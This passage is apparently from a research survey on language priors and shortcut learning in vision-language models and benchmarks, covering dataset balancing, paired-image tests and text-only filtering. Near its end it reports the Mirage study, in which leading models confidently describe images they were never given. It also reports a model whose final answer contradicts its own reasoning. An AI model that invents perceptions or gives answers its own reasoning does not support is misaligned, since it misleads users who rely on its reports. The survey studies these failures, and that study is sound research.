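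The comparison between models is more informative because all of them are tested on the same questions. Learned-Mixin +H beats plain UpDn on only three of the nine tests, by less than a point each time, and scores eight points lower on the ordinary test. LXMERT has no special protection against shortcuts, but it was pretrained on a large collection of images and text, and it scores best on all nine tests. Making a model better at relating words to images evidently helped more than training it to rely less on particular patterns.

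### NLVR2 controls the sentences

The mined rules work because a question in VQA v2 has at most a few balancing photographs, and because its partner photograph may differ in many ways. The NLVR2 dataset, introduced in *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (Suhr, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), is stricter about the text. A model is given two photographs side by side and has to decide whether a sentence about them is true, for example that the left one has more birds than the right one.

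To collect the sentences, they searched the web for sets of eight similar photographs, such as groups of acorns, and divided each set at random into four pairs. A worker chose two of the pairs and wrote a sentence that was true of both and false of the other two. Another worker checked each label. VQA's workers had sometimes found no suitable second photograph for an existing question. This method avoids that problem because the worker writes the sentence to fit photographs already collected. The dataset has 107,292 examples with 29,680 different sentences.

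A network given only the sentence scored 51.1% on the public test, the same as always answering "true". A network given only the photographs scored 51.9%, and people scored about 96%. Suhr and colleagues concluded that the task requires both inputs. But the evidence about the photographs was weak at the time, because the best system with both inputs scored only 54.8%. Networks that could hardly learn the task might also have missed a pattern in the photographs.

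### A possible bias in the photographs

Workers chose which photographs to make the sentence true of, and their choices may follow a pattern. Suhr and Artzi (2019) checked for this in *NLVR2 Visual Bias Analysis*, using pairs of photographs that appear several times in the training data with different sentences. If the labels were independent of the photographs, half of the pairs that appear twice should have the same label both times.

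| Times a pair occurs | Number of pairs | Same label every time | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 33,866 | 21,267 (62.8%) | 16,933 (50%) |
| 3 | 345 | 128 (37.1%) | 86 (25%) |
| 4 | 377 | 103 (27.3%) | 47 (12.5%) |

The excess is too large to be due to chance. Most repeated pairs come from sets that two workers saw, and both workers may have found it easiest to write a true sentence about the two pairs that looked most alike. If so, the pattern depends on the other photographs in the set, and a model may be unable to exploit it because it never receives those photographs.

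Suhr and Artzi also calculated the worst case, a program that ignores the sentence but somehow knows the most common label for each pair of photographs. It would score 83.53% on the development data, but bias accounts for only four or five points of that. Of the 6,982 examples, 1,120 involve pairs that occur only once, and the program gets all of these right automatically. It also gets right all 3,562 examples in which a pair occurs twice with the same label, and half of the 2,300 in which the labels differ. If the labels had been random, these last two groups would have been about equal in size, and the program would still have scored about 79%.

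To test this directly, they selected examples in which each pair of photographs occurs once with a true sentence and once with a false one. LXMERT scored 74.0% on this balanced part of the development data and 74.9% on the whole. On the unreleased test set, it scored 76.6% on the balanced part and 76.2% on the whole. *Reasoning over Vision and Language* (2021) later used the same subsets and also found no undesirable reliance on image biases in its models. These models made little or no use of the bias in the labels.

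An earlier dataset, NLVR, had controlled both inputs by using artificial images. For every image that made a sentence true, another image with exactly the same objects in a different arrangement made it false. This approach limited the variety of the images. *A Surprising Failure?* (2024), which tests multimodal language models on NLVR, describes images that contain only stacked squares or scattered shapes.

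### Competency problems

These cases raise the question of which regularities a dataset should be free of. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a radical answer for tasks that require understanding language: all correlations between a single simple feature and the label are spurious. A feature here is usually the presence of a word. "Amazing" occurs mostly in favourable film reviews, but "not amazing" and sarcasm exist, and a competent reader takes them into account. In a competency problem, therefore,

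P(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (number of labels)

for every label y and every feature xᵢ. All the information about the label lies in how the features combine.

To describe how artifacts arise, Gardner and colleagues imagine a person who draws examples from such an ideal dataset. When feature xᵢ appears with one of two labels, the person rejects the example with probability r and draws again. Among the accepted examples with this feature, the share with the other label is

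1 / (2 − r)

which rises from 50% when r is 0 to 100% when r is 1. In these terms, the 98% of "yes" answers to "Is there a clock" in VQA v1 would correspond to a person who rejects about 98% of the "no" cases.

Their statistical test compares the observed share p̂ of a label among the n examples that contain a feature with the ideal share p₀:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n)

In the helmet example, the answer is "yes" for 80 of the 100 photographs with a bicycle, so z = (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.05 = 6. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words from a dataset of sentence pairs and corrected for the number of tests, which puts the threshold for z at about 5. They found many more artifacts than earlier studies, which had looked only for extreme correlations.

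They also argue that datasets deviate more and more from the ideal as they grow. This is because a larger dataset gives stronger evidence of a bias of the same size. If 55% of the examples with a word have a certain label, z is 1 for 100 examples and 10 for 10,000. Models can still learn such mild skews. Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to a model trained on the same dataset. Words with a high z for a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with a low z. One-word inputs are unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the effect within real sentences may differ.

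### When small edits remove an artifact

A complementary image is a kind of edit, since it changes part of an example and usually the answer. Gardner and colleagues asked when a set of edited examples is free of single-feature artifacts. Let s be the probability that an edit changes the label, given that the feature is present afterwards, and let e be the probability that the edit adds or removes the feature. If these probabilities are independent of each other and of the features, the edited set is unbiased only in three cases:

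- the original data had no bias in that feature (r = 0)
- every edit adds or removes the feature (e = 1), which is impractical for language
- half of the edits change the label (s = 1/2)

The advice to change the label only half the time seems to contradict the design of complementary pairs, which aim to change it always. The difference is that the condition concerns the edited examples alone. If 98% of the original answers to a question are "yes" and every new photograph reverses the answer, 98% of the new answers are "no". VQA v2 keeps the old photographs too, and the two skews cancel. In general, if q is the original share of "yes" and s the share of reversals, the share in the combined data is

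[q + q × (1 − s) + (1 − q) × s] / 2

For a skewed question, this equals 1/2 only if s = 1. Every complementary pair must therefore reverse the answer, and both members must stay in the dataset.

This cancellation works only for features that the two members share. They always share the words of the question, but they share the bicycle only if the second photograph also has one. A worker who pairs helmeted cyclists with bareheaded pedestrians makes the bicycle a better predictor of the answer than it was before balancing. Clipart pairs that differ in one or two objects therefore balance more of the picture than two separate photographs do.

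Gardner and colleagues examined edits that researchers made to two text datasets. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, the median s per word was 0.43, and almost no word in the edited questions had a detectable artifact. For film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited texts were about as skewed as the originals. The contrast fits the theory, although a small set of edits can also pass the test because it contains too few examples of each word. Gardner and colleagues treat their result as a guideline because people's edits never meet the independence assumptions.

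### Correlation is not enough to identify a shortcut

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that researchers need more than a correlation to decide what to remove. Suppose both "pizza" and "amazing" predict favourable reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the judgment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Both words violate the condition for a competency problem, but only "pizza" is irrelevant to the label.

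Conversely, if negated and plain statements are equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews, neither "not" nor "delicious" predicts the label by itself, yet changing either one reverses it. In Eisenstein's toy grammar, the condition holds for all features only at one exact balance of probabilities, which real data will almost never reach. He concludes that finding harmful correlations requires knowledge of the subject. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes a similar distinction and argues that features that matter to the label but don't determine it are the more common kind in language tasks.

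In the helmet example, the bicycle corresponds to "pizza", because removing it from the picture would not change the correct answer. The helmet on the man's head corresponds to "amazing". Both predict "yes" for this question, and only someone who knows what the question means can tell which one a model should use.

### Too little balancing and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing can't remove every shortcut without also removing what a model should learn. They use VQA v2 as an example of the practice they criticise. The table illustrates both parts of the argument with only two features. Its third column contains an invented dataset, and its last column contains copies added to balance that dataset further.

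| Question | In the picture | Answer | Answer in the added copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is he wearing a helmet? | bicycle | yes | no |
| Is he wearing a helmet? | no bicycle | no | yes |
| Is he bareheaded? | bicycle | no | yes |
| Is he bareheaded? | no bicycle | yes | no |

Without the copies, each question has one "yes" and one "no", and so do the pictures with a bicycle and those without. Neither the question nor the presence of a bicycle predicts the answer alone, but together they predict it perfectly. A model can memorise the four combinations without looking at anyone's head. Schwartz and Stanovsky give a similar example from language, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often in positive and negative phrases, but a model that has memorised "very good" as positive will misjudge "not very good".

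The copies give every combination one "yes" and one "no", which removes the shortcut. But if "helmet on his head" replaces "bicycle", the third column contains the correct answers and the added copies are false. A procedure that balances every combination of features would add the copies in both cases, leaving nothing to learn.

Nobody deliberately balances all combinations, but Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that some researchers filter datasets by removing the examples that are easy for a model. Repeating this with stronger models removes subtler regularities, and an extremely capable filter would leave only examples without any usable pattern. They accept that balancing can remove some shortcuts and help models generalise, but leave open whether some intermediate degree of balance removes all shortcuts and keeps enough to learn from. The bicycle example suggests that choosing the right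 degree can't be enough, since the harmful combination and the useful one both consist of one question and one object.

### Priors as knowledge

Their other objection is that some priors are worth keeping even if balancing could remove them. Someone who asks who the US president is, without further context, wants the current one, although the answer would be different for 2019 or for a television series. Such defaults help people understand statements that omit most of the context. By the same reasoning, a model that can't make out the colour of a banana in a dark photograph should guess yellow.

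Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social biases, such as links between professions and gender, where a default can do harm. They would also rather have a model report uncertainty or request more information than always guess. For example, they gave a sentiment classifier an ambiguous sentence about a film that, "to my great surprise", turned out differently than the writer expected, and the classifier labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence.

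A default is useful only if clear evidence overrides it, and in present-day models it can fail to do so. *Seeing vs. Believing* (2026) describes a model that had to choose whether a picture showed a father guiding a girl on a bicycle or a girl guiding her father on one. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the girl was not on the bicycle and chose the unusual option, but it then gave the usual one as its final answer. One case doesn't show how common this failure is, but only a picture that contradicts the default could have revealed it.

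### Balanced tests without balanced training

The best reply to Schwartz and Stanovsky is that their argument concerns training data. A model doesn't need to learn from a test set, so the test set can leave out regularities that the model may usefully learn elsewhere. A model can learn from ordinary photographs that cyclists usually wear helmets, and then be tested on photographs in which half of the cyclists don't. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves recommend building large test sets instead of large training sets.

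A test also doesn't need to balance every combination of features. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) propose that experts make small changes to existing test examples, usually reversing the label, and leave the training data unchanged. They call each group of such variants a contrast set, and advise against training on similar sets because a model could learn new shortcuts from them.

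For NLVR2, they changed words in the sentence or replaced one of the photographs. One original sentence says that two chow dogs of similar colour and pose are face to face in one image. Some variants change the sentence to describe cats, three dogs or differently coloured dogs, while another keeps the sentence but replaces a photograph to make it false. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 76.4% on the original test to 61.1% on 994 such variants, where guessing would score about 50%. It got the original and all its variants right in 30.1% of the sets.

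The last figure is less bad than it looks, because a set contains about two variants and one original on average, and a model with these accuracies and unrelated errors would get about 27% of the sets completely right. The drop in accuracy is more informative, although some variants may simply be harder than the originals. On four text datasets, people did almost as well on the variants as on the originals, but the researchers didn't make this comparison for NLVR2.

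A contrast set can prove that a model fails near a given example, but not that it has understood the task, because nobody can write every possible variant. The same limit applies to complementary pairs in a test. Suppose the question is whether a cyclist is wearing a helmet, and the pair shows one cyclist with a helmet and one without. A model that answers correctly for both images cannot be relying on the bicycle alone, but if only the helmeted cyclist is in racing clothes, it may be relying on the clothes.

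## Paired images as tests for pretrained models, 2022–2026

By 2022, the strongest models no longer learned mainly from datasets like VQA v2. They first trained on images and captions gathered from the web, a stage called pretraining. CLIP, a widely used network that estimates how well a caption fits an image, learned from 400 million captioned images. Goyal and colleagues needed a worker's judgement for each of about 614,000 questions, and nobody can repeat that for a collection 650 times as large. Web captions also have no fixed questions and answers, so it isn't clear which frequencies to balance.

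Researchers could still balance the tests. A test for a pretrained model needs no training set, so the model can't learn the annotators' habits from thousands of similar examples, as question-only networks had done on VQA v1. The test can also be small enough for experts to write by hand.

### Two images and two captions with the same words

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) pairs captions as well as images. Each item has two photographs and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Four experts wrote 400 items using licensed photographs from Getty Images.

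The model gives each of the four combinations a score s(C, I) for how well caption C fits image I. If C₁ belongs to I₁ and C₂ to I₂, an item counts towards

- the text score if s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₂, I₁) and s(C₂, I₂) > s(C₁, I₂), so each image gets its own caption
- the image score if s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₂) and s(C₂, I₂) > s(C₂, I₁), so each caption gets its own image
- the group score if all four inequalities hold.

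With random scores, each of the first two measures requires two independent comparisons to come out right, each with a 50% chance, so chance is 25%. The group score requires the two correct combinations to score higher than the other two. There are six ways to choose two combinations out of four, so chance is 1/6, or 16.67%.

A model that ignores the images gets zero on all three measures, as does one that ignores word order. To get the text score, the first model would have to rank C₁ above C₂ and also C₂ above C₁, which is impossible. The second gives both captions the same score for any image.

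The table shows some of the first results in percent. All the models date from 2022 or earlier.

| Who or what answers | Text score | Image score | Group score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| VinVL | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.50 |
| FLAVA | 32.25 | 20.50 | 14.25 |
| CLIP | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| Chance | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |

No model had a group score above chance. As with the clipart pairs, a score well below chance suggests that a model repeats its choice, either preferring the same caption for both images or the same image for both captions. Thrush and colleagues saw this most clearly when both photographs came from the same series, with the same people and background. Most models got none of those groups right.

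### Small size and ambiguous items

With 400 items, VinVL's group score of 14.5% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so it is not reliably below chance. Its lead over FLAVA is a single item. The test is too small to rank similar models, but the 71-point gap between people and the best model is far too large to be sampling error.

Some items are ambiguous. One caption reads "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them", and the other puts "with the magnifying glass" at the end. All ten people who judged the first caption accepted it for both photographs. On items that depend on such subtle preferences, people's group score was 41%. They saw one image and one caption at a time, and Thrush and colleagues expect that they would have done better if they had seen both images and both captions together.

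*Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) argues more broadly that many Winoground items are difficult for reasons other than word order. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), 19.5% of the items require complex reasoning, and 12.5% contain unusual or nearly ungrammatical text.

These two sets of items can't explain most of the gap. Without them, at least 272 items remain. VinVL got 58 groups right in total, so even if all 58 were among the remaining items, its score on those would be only 21%. The objection matters more when interpreting a failure on a single item, which may not mean that the model confused the word order.

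### Tests that changed only the caption

Every Winoground caption is correct for one image and incorrect for another. Several tests from the same period used only one image per item, with a correct caption and an incorrect one. A program made the incorrect caption by replacing, swapping or shuffling words in the correct one, or by adding "not".

This design does not ensure that a model needs the image. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *SugarCrepe* that many of the wrong captions were absurd, such as "The grass is eating the horse", or ungrammatical. They tried Vera, which estimates how plausible a statement is, and a grammar checker, neither of which receives the image. Choosing the caption with the higher score beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten tasks. Like the decoys in Visual7W, the wrong captions could be identified without the image.

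To repair this, Hsieh and colleagues built a new test of 7,512 items in three steps:

1. ChatGPT wrote wrong captions that were grammatical and made sense. For two bears fighting in the water, the older procedure had produced bears fighting "in the soda", while ChatGPT wrote about a flock of ducks fighting in the water.
2. People removed any caption that happened to be true of the image.
3. A program measured how much Vera and the grammar checker preferred the right caption to the wrong one in each item. For every group of items where they favoured the right caption by a certain amount, it kept equally many where they favoured the wrong caption by that amount, and discarded the surplus.

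Vera then scored about 49% and the grammar checker 50%, where chance is 50%. The third step guarantees chance-level scores only for these two programs. A text-only model that detects some other regularity could still beat chance, whereas no text-only model can score above zero on Winoground.

The old flaw had also made a training method look more effective than it was. Some researchers had fine-tuned CLIP (trained it further) on wrong captions of the same kind. Hsieh and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, training on swapped words raised accuracy on swaps made by the old rules from 68.8% to 94.5%, but on SugarCrepe's swaps only from 70.8% to 76.2%. Most of the apparent gain evidently came from learning to recognise badly made captions.

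Another weakness of changing only the text is that it can change how difficult the question is. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) kept 540 images fixed and had an AI model write four new versions of each question. The AI model wrote the hardest version using only the image. All eleven VLMs tested did worse on that version. Phi-4 Multimodal, for example, fell from 49.8% on the original questions to 10.0%.

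They attribute such losses to reliance on the text, but their own control makes this doubtful. Without the images, six of the models answered only 5% to 9% of the original questions correctly, so guessing from the text alone can explain few of the original correct answers. The new questions were probably just harder. Complementary pairs avoid the same confusion because the question stays the same.

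### Images that an encoder confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) again paired one question with two images, but used images that CLIP has trouble distinguishing. Many VLMs use CLIP's image encoder, which turns an image into lists of numbers, and pass its output to a language model. If two images produce nearly the same numbers, the language model has little information for telling them apart.

To find such images, the researchers compared CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without text. They kept pairs whose similarity was above 0.95 according to CLIP but below 0.6 according to DINOv2, on a scale where 1 means that an encoder's vectors for the two images point in the same direction. They then examined each pair and wrote a question about a visible difference, for example "Is the dog facing left or right?" The test, MMVP, has 150 pairs. A model receives each image separately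 and scores a point only if it answers correctly for both, so random guessing would score 25%.

People answered 95.7% of the single questions correctly. In late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above chance, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people. LLaVA-1.5, an open model built on CLIP, scored 24.7%, and its predecessor, LLaVA, scored about 6%.

Such low scores can come from poor vision rather than language priors. A model that can't tell two images apart will usually give the same answer for both, even if it has no general preference for either answer. *Eyes Wide Shut?* reports two results that support this explanation. LLaVA-1.5 tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP, such as orientation, with a correlation above 0.7. Giving LLaVA the output of both encoders raised its score from 5.5% to 16.7% without making it worse at following instructions, while higher image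 resolution alone added only half a point.

The second result is partly due to the test's design, which includes only differences that DINOv2 detects and CLIP misses. For LLaVA-1.5, the same change added only 3.3 points. Still, MMVP shows that low pair accuracy can have causes other than priors. Image pairs reveal that a model's answers don't follow the image, but further experiments are needed to determine why.

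### Two images and two questions with alternating answers

*NaturalBench* (2024) combines paired images with paired questions. Its builders searched collections of captioned photographs for pairs that CLIP and a similar model matched with the wrong captions. They then gave both captions to ChatGPT and asked for one question with the answer "yes" for the first image and "no" for the second, and another with the opposite answers. Two people checked every answer, and a question stayed only if they agreed. The method automates finding a similar image and writing a question that separates the two images, which are the most laborious parts of making complementary pairs.

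The English part has 7,600 image-question combinations, in groups of four. It includes the question "Are the two people looking in the same direction?", but the second question in the table is invented to complete the group.

| Question | Image 1 | Image 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are the two people looking in the same direction? | yes | no |
| Are the two people facing each other? | no | yes |

Besides ordinary accuracy, NaturalBench has three stricter measures. Question accuracy requires answering a question correctly for both images, image accuracy requires answering both questions about an image correctly, and group accuracy requires getting all four answers right. Random guessing scores 25%, 25% and 6.25%.

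As with the clipart pairs, a model that sees only the question answers correctly for exactly one of the two images. Its question accuracy is therefore zero, and so is its group accuracy, which requires correct answers to both questions for both images.

Image accuracy doesn't have this property. A question-only model that answers "yes" to the first question in the table and "no" to the second gets both questions right for image 1 and both wrong for image 2. If it did this in every group, its image accuracy would be 50%. Image accuracy instead detects models that ignore the question, because they give both questions about an image the same answer and score zero.

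GPT-3.5, trained without images on half of the questions and answers, did no better than chance on the other half. The table shows results in percent for models that receive the images. The newest models in it, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are from 2025.

| Who or what answers | Single answers | Question accuracy | Image accuracy | Group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 |
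| o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 14.8 |
| BLIP-2 (3B) | 56.2 | 14.0 | 17.1 | 2.1 |

### Failing to see a difference or failing to act on it

Group accuracy makes models look very weak partly because it requires all four answers to be right. A model that gets each answer right with a probability of 0.861, independently of the others, gets all four right 55.0% of the time, which is almost exactly o3's score.

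The published scores also show how often a model repeats its answer. As with the clipart pairs, these are the cases where it is right for exactly one image, so

share of repeated answers = 2 × (single accuracy − question accuracy)

BLIP-2 gives the same answer to both images in 84% of pairs, compared with the 49% expected if its errors were unrelated. The figures are 59% and 43% for LLaVA-1.5, 34% and 30% for GPT-4o, and 25% and 24% for o3, so the excess has nearly disappeared in the newest of these models. o3 may still favour certain answers, because some pairs are much easier than others, which would make repetition rarer than the calculation assumes and could hide such a preference.

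*NaturalBench* tests more directly whether models detect the differences between paired images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's probability for "yes" exceeds its probability for "no" by 0.6 for an image where "yes" is correct and by 0.2 for one where "no" is correct. The model answers "yes" both times, even though it correctly favors "yes" less for the second image. If it answered "yes" only when the gap exceeded 0.4, both answers would be right.

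Choosing such a threshold for each pair, which forces the model to give two different answers, raises GPT-4o's question accuracy from 65.0% to 94.0% and LLaVA-1.5's from 38.6% to 86.2%. Part of the gain is due to chance, since guessing between two orders is right half the time. But if GPT-4o had detected no difference between the images in the 35% of cases it originally failed, guessing would have raised its accuracy only to 82.5%. In many of these cases, then, the difference did affect the model's output but was too weak to overcome its bias toward one answer.

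The adjustment can serve only as a diagnosis, because it requires knowing which images belong together. It also points to a different failure from the one in MMVP, where the encoder may lose the difference between the images before the language model receives anything. Both failures lower pair accuracy.

### Images edited to contradict familiar facts

A preference for one answer should matter most when a fact is almost always true. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision Language Models are Biased* with pictures of familiar things that have one detail changed. For some pictures, they had an image generator draw 91 kinds of animal and then add a leg to each, giving 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. People discarded unclear results. They asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

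They first showed five leading models from early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, unaltered pictures of most of the subjects. All five identified and counted everything correctly. The table gives their average accuracy on the test itself.

| Subject | What is unusual | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animals | one extra leg | 2.12 |
| Car and shoe logos | a changed element, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6.13 |
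| Flags | one star or stripe too many or too few | 9.25 |
| Chess pieces | one piece missing or replaced | 26.25 |
| Game boards | one row or column too many or too few | 2.26 |
| Optical illusions | half are altered so that the usual answer is wrong | 50.87 |
| Patterned grids | one cell breaks the pattern | 22.44 |

The overall average is 17.05%, but the illusions inflate it because they use yes/no questions and include unaltered versions. Without the illusions, the average is 11.4%.

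The models' wrong answers were usually the expected ones. Over the whole test, 75.7% of the answers matched what is normally true, such as four legs for a dog. When Vo and colleagues asked yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models scored 100% on the original images and 25% on the altered ones, where random guessing would score 50%.

An original image and its altered copy form a complementary pair, but here the model relies on the prior P(answer | question, recognised object) rather than the language prior P(answer | question). The question "How many legs does this animal have?" doesn't reveal whether the answer is two or four. The model needs the image to recognise a chicken, and then gives the number of legs that chickens usually have. This shortcut combines words and objects, like the rules that Dancette and colleagues found in VQA v2. Removing the image would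 hide the shortcut, since the model could no longer recognise the chicken.

The patterned grids show that an expectation can also come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues invented these grids, so no model can have memorised them, yet 43% of the answers about the odd cell matched the pattern of the surrounding cells.

### Is the changed detail simply hard to see?

An extra leg or stripe is a small part of the picture, so the models may have failed because they couldn't make out small details. Some of the results fit this explanation. Accuracy was 0.44% on car logos, which are often tiny, and 17.57% on shoe logos. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some images are evidently hard to judge quickly.

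Vo and colleagues reply with three results. Changing the image resolution made little difference. A simple classifier given only the output of VLMs' image encoders counted legs with 95.26% accuracy, so that output contained information about the extra leg. Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and lowered the share of expected answers from 75.7% to 35.1%.

The classifier result is the strongest evidence against a purely visual explanation. But the classifier needs a model's internal numbers, which aren't available for the five commercial models, so their encoders may be better or worse. The background result is harder to interpret, because removing a background can take away cues about what is usual but also makes the object easier to examine.

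The two explanations are compatible. The odds calculation for the clipart scenes implies that a model gives the usual answer whenever the evidence against it is too weak, and the evidence against "dogs have four legs" has to be very strong. Poor visual perception alone would produce errors in both directions, such as counting six legs on a five-legged dog. The errors instead tended to match the expected answers, which shows that priors determined the answer in most of the unclear cases.

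### Scores of 2026 models on altered images

*CDH-Bench* (March 2026) compares images that agree with common sense to images that contradict it. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the models tested.

| Model | Yes/no, usual | Yes/no, contradicting | Multiple choice, usual | Multiple choice, contradicting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.67 | 90.33 | 89.00 | 81.67 |
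| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91.33 | 83.67 | 94.33 | 71.67 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 91.67 | 76.67 | 91.67 | 64.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.33 | 63.67 | 94.65 | 58.86 |

On the yes/no questions, the four models' ranking on ordinary images is exactly reversed on the other images. A test with only ordinary images would have put GPT-5.4 first. Part of its lead probably came from a preference for the usual answer, which also lowered its score by 30 points when the answer was unusual. Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that a model can avoid a large drop, though it too lost seven points on the multiple-choice questions.

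Models have also improved on the images with extra legs and stripes. *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) reported scores of 50.8% for GPT-6 Luna, 62.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 74.7% for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. It used 128 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about eight points, and its mix of subjects may differ from the original test's. But the rise from 17% is too large for either to explain.

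In their main experiment, they let Qwen3.8-27B propose aids for its own work and trained the effect of two of them into its weights. A finer view of the image raised its score only from 74.7% to 78.4%, while adding a counting procedure raised it to 91.1%. Most of the model's remaining errors apparently came from careless counting rather than a lack of visual detail. The model had developed the aids on other questions from the same test, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of altered image.

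### Training on paired and altered images

If image pairs expose a model's preference for the usual answer, training on them might reduce it. *NaturalBench* tested this by training models on half of the benchmark and evaluating them on the other half. Group accuracy rose by about nine points for LLaVA-1.5 and ten for GPT-4o. These gains must depend on the images, because GPT-3.5 gained nothing from the same questions without them. The gains may still come largely from a more even balance between "yes" and "no" answers rather than from better visual perception. The threshold experiment shows that correcting this balance would raise scores a great deal.

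Training on altered images doesn't necessarily help. Zhang, Dong and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on questions from five tests, including the one with altered animals and logos. Two standard training methods raised the model's score on that test from 74.7% to 76.3% and 76.8%, gains about as large as the variation between runs. The questions were not paired, so the result doesn't show what pairs would have added.

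In *Moground*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train models for the opposite ability, keeping an answer when something irrelevant changes. One item is a question about the colour of a flag in a painting. The flag is pink, and the caption discusses Greek mythology without mentioning the flag. The researchers measured how often a model that answered correctly from the image alone changed to a wrong answer when it also received the caption. Among seven open models, this happened in 3.4% to 13.6% of cases, more often in those that were worse at answering from images.

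Training on items whose answer lies in only the image or only the text reduced these changes by 29% to 51% and lowered scores on standard tests by 0.1 points. Complementary pairs don't test whether a model keeps its answer when it should, since a correct model always changes its answer between the two images. A model could therefore do well on pairs and still abandon a correct answer when given an irrelevant caption.

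## Large models that answer with the image removed, and the filtering of benchmarks, 2024–2026

Most VLM benchmarks still pair each question with a single image, so a model may answer some questions correctly without using the image. The question-only networks of 2015 could guess answers because they had trained on questions from VQA v1. A VLM can guess without that training because its language model has already learned a great deal about the world. Its training text may also include the test questions and answers, since developers collect that text from the public web, where many of them are posted.

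Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), who built *DatBench*, give examples of questions that models answer without the image. One asks how many stages a mosquito's development has, which is general knowledge. Another asks how often the digit 2 appears in the numbers from 1 to 30, which a model can work out from the text. For "What color is the toilet?", "white" is the usual answer. Only the toilet question can have a complementary pair, because the other two have the same answer whatever the image shows. A test builder can only rewrite or remove those two.

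Two benchmarks from 2024, MMStar and MMMU-Pro, were among the first for vision-language models (VLMs) to systematically remove questions that models can answer without the image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* introduced MMStar. MMMU-Pro is a filtered version of MMMU, a collection of university-level questions about pictures and diagrams.

### Text-only scores in 2026

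In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five inexpensive models the text of 23,250 questions from 18 widely used tests, without the images, and collected eight answers to each question from each model. The answers were correct 66.7% of the time on AI2D, a test about school science diagrams, and 51.2% of the time on MMMU. Most of these questions have about four options, so guessing would score roughly 25%.

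They then removed every question on which the average text-only accuracy was above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions. This eliminated 9,465 questions, or 40.7%. Two more filters removed questions that nearly all models answer correctly with the image, and questions with faulty answers or scoring. The final collection has 7,262 questions. Only 15.7% of MMMU's questions remained, compared with 96.0% of those from ZeroBench, a test designed to be extremely hard.

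For *DatBench*, Joshi and colleagues usually removed a question if any of their 27 models (1 to 10 billion parameters) answered it correctly from the text alone. They removed questions that are easier to guess, such as counting questions, only if several models answered correctly. The table compares the share of questions removed with the average gain in accuracy from adding the image.

| Skill | Questions removed (%) | Gain from the image (points) |
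| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics and logic | 47.8 | 13.0 |
| Counting | 41.6 | 60.2 |
| Locating objects | 27.7 | 42.3 |
| Spatial reasoning | 19.0 | 14.9 |

The two measures give different results because over 40% of the counting questions can be solved without the image by at least a few models, but a typical model still needs the image to count. Joshi and colleagues take the small gain on spatial reasoning as a sign that models rely on the text. That is doubtful, because most of the models score only 7% to 26% on the original spatial questions even with the image, so a gain of 15 points may be nearly all of their score.

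Answer options also help models guess. When Joshi and colleagues removed AI2D's options and had the models write their own answers, average accuracy with the diagrams still shown fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. Part of this drop occurred because writing an answer is harder than choosing one.

### Describing images that don't exist

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, studied what models write when the image is missing. They call it a mirage when a model describes, without expressing doubt, an image it never received. To measure this, they wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, with no images attached, in 20 categories from chest X-rays to newspapers. GPT-5 judged the responses, and those that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as mirages.

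The leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions on average. A common instruction to base all statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate in one response. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

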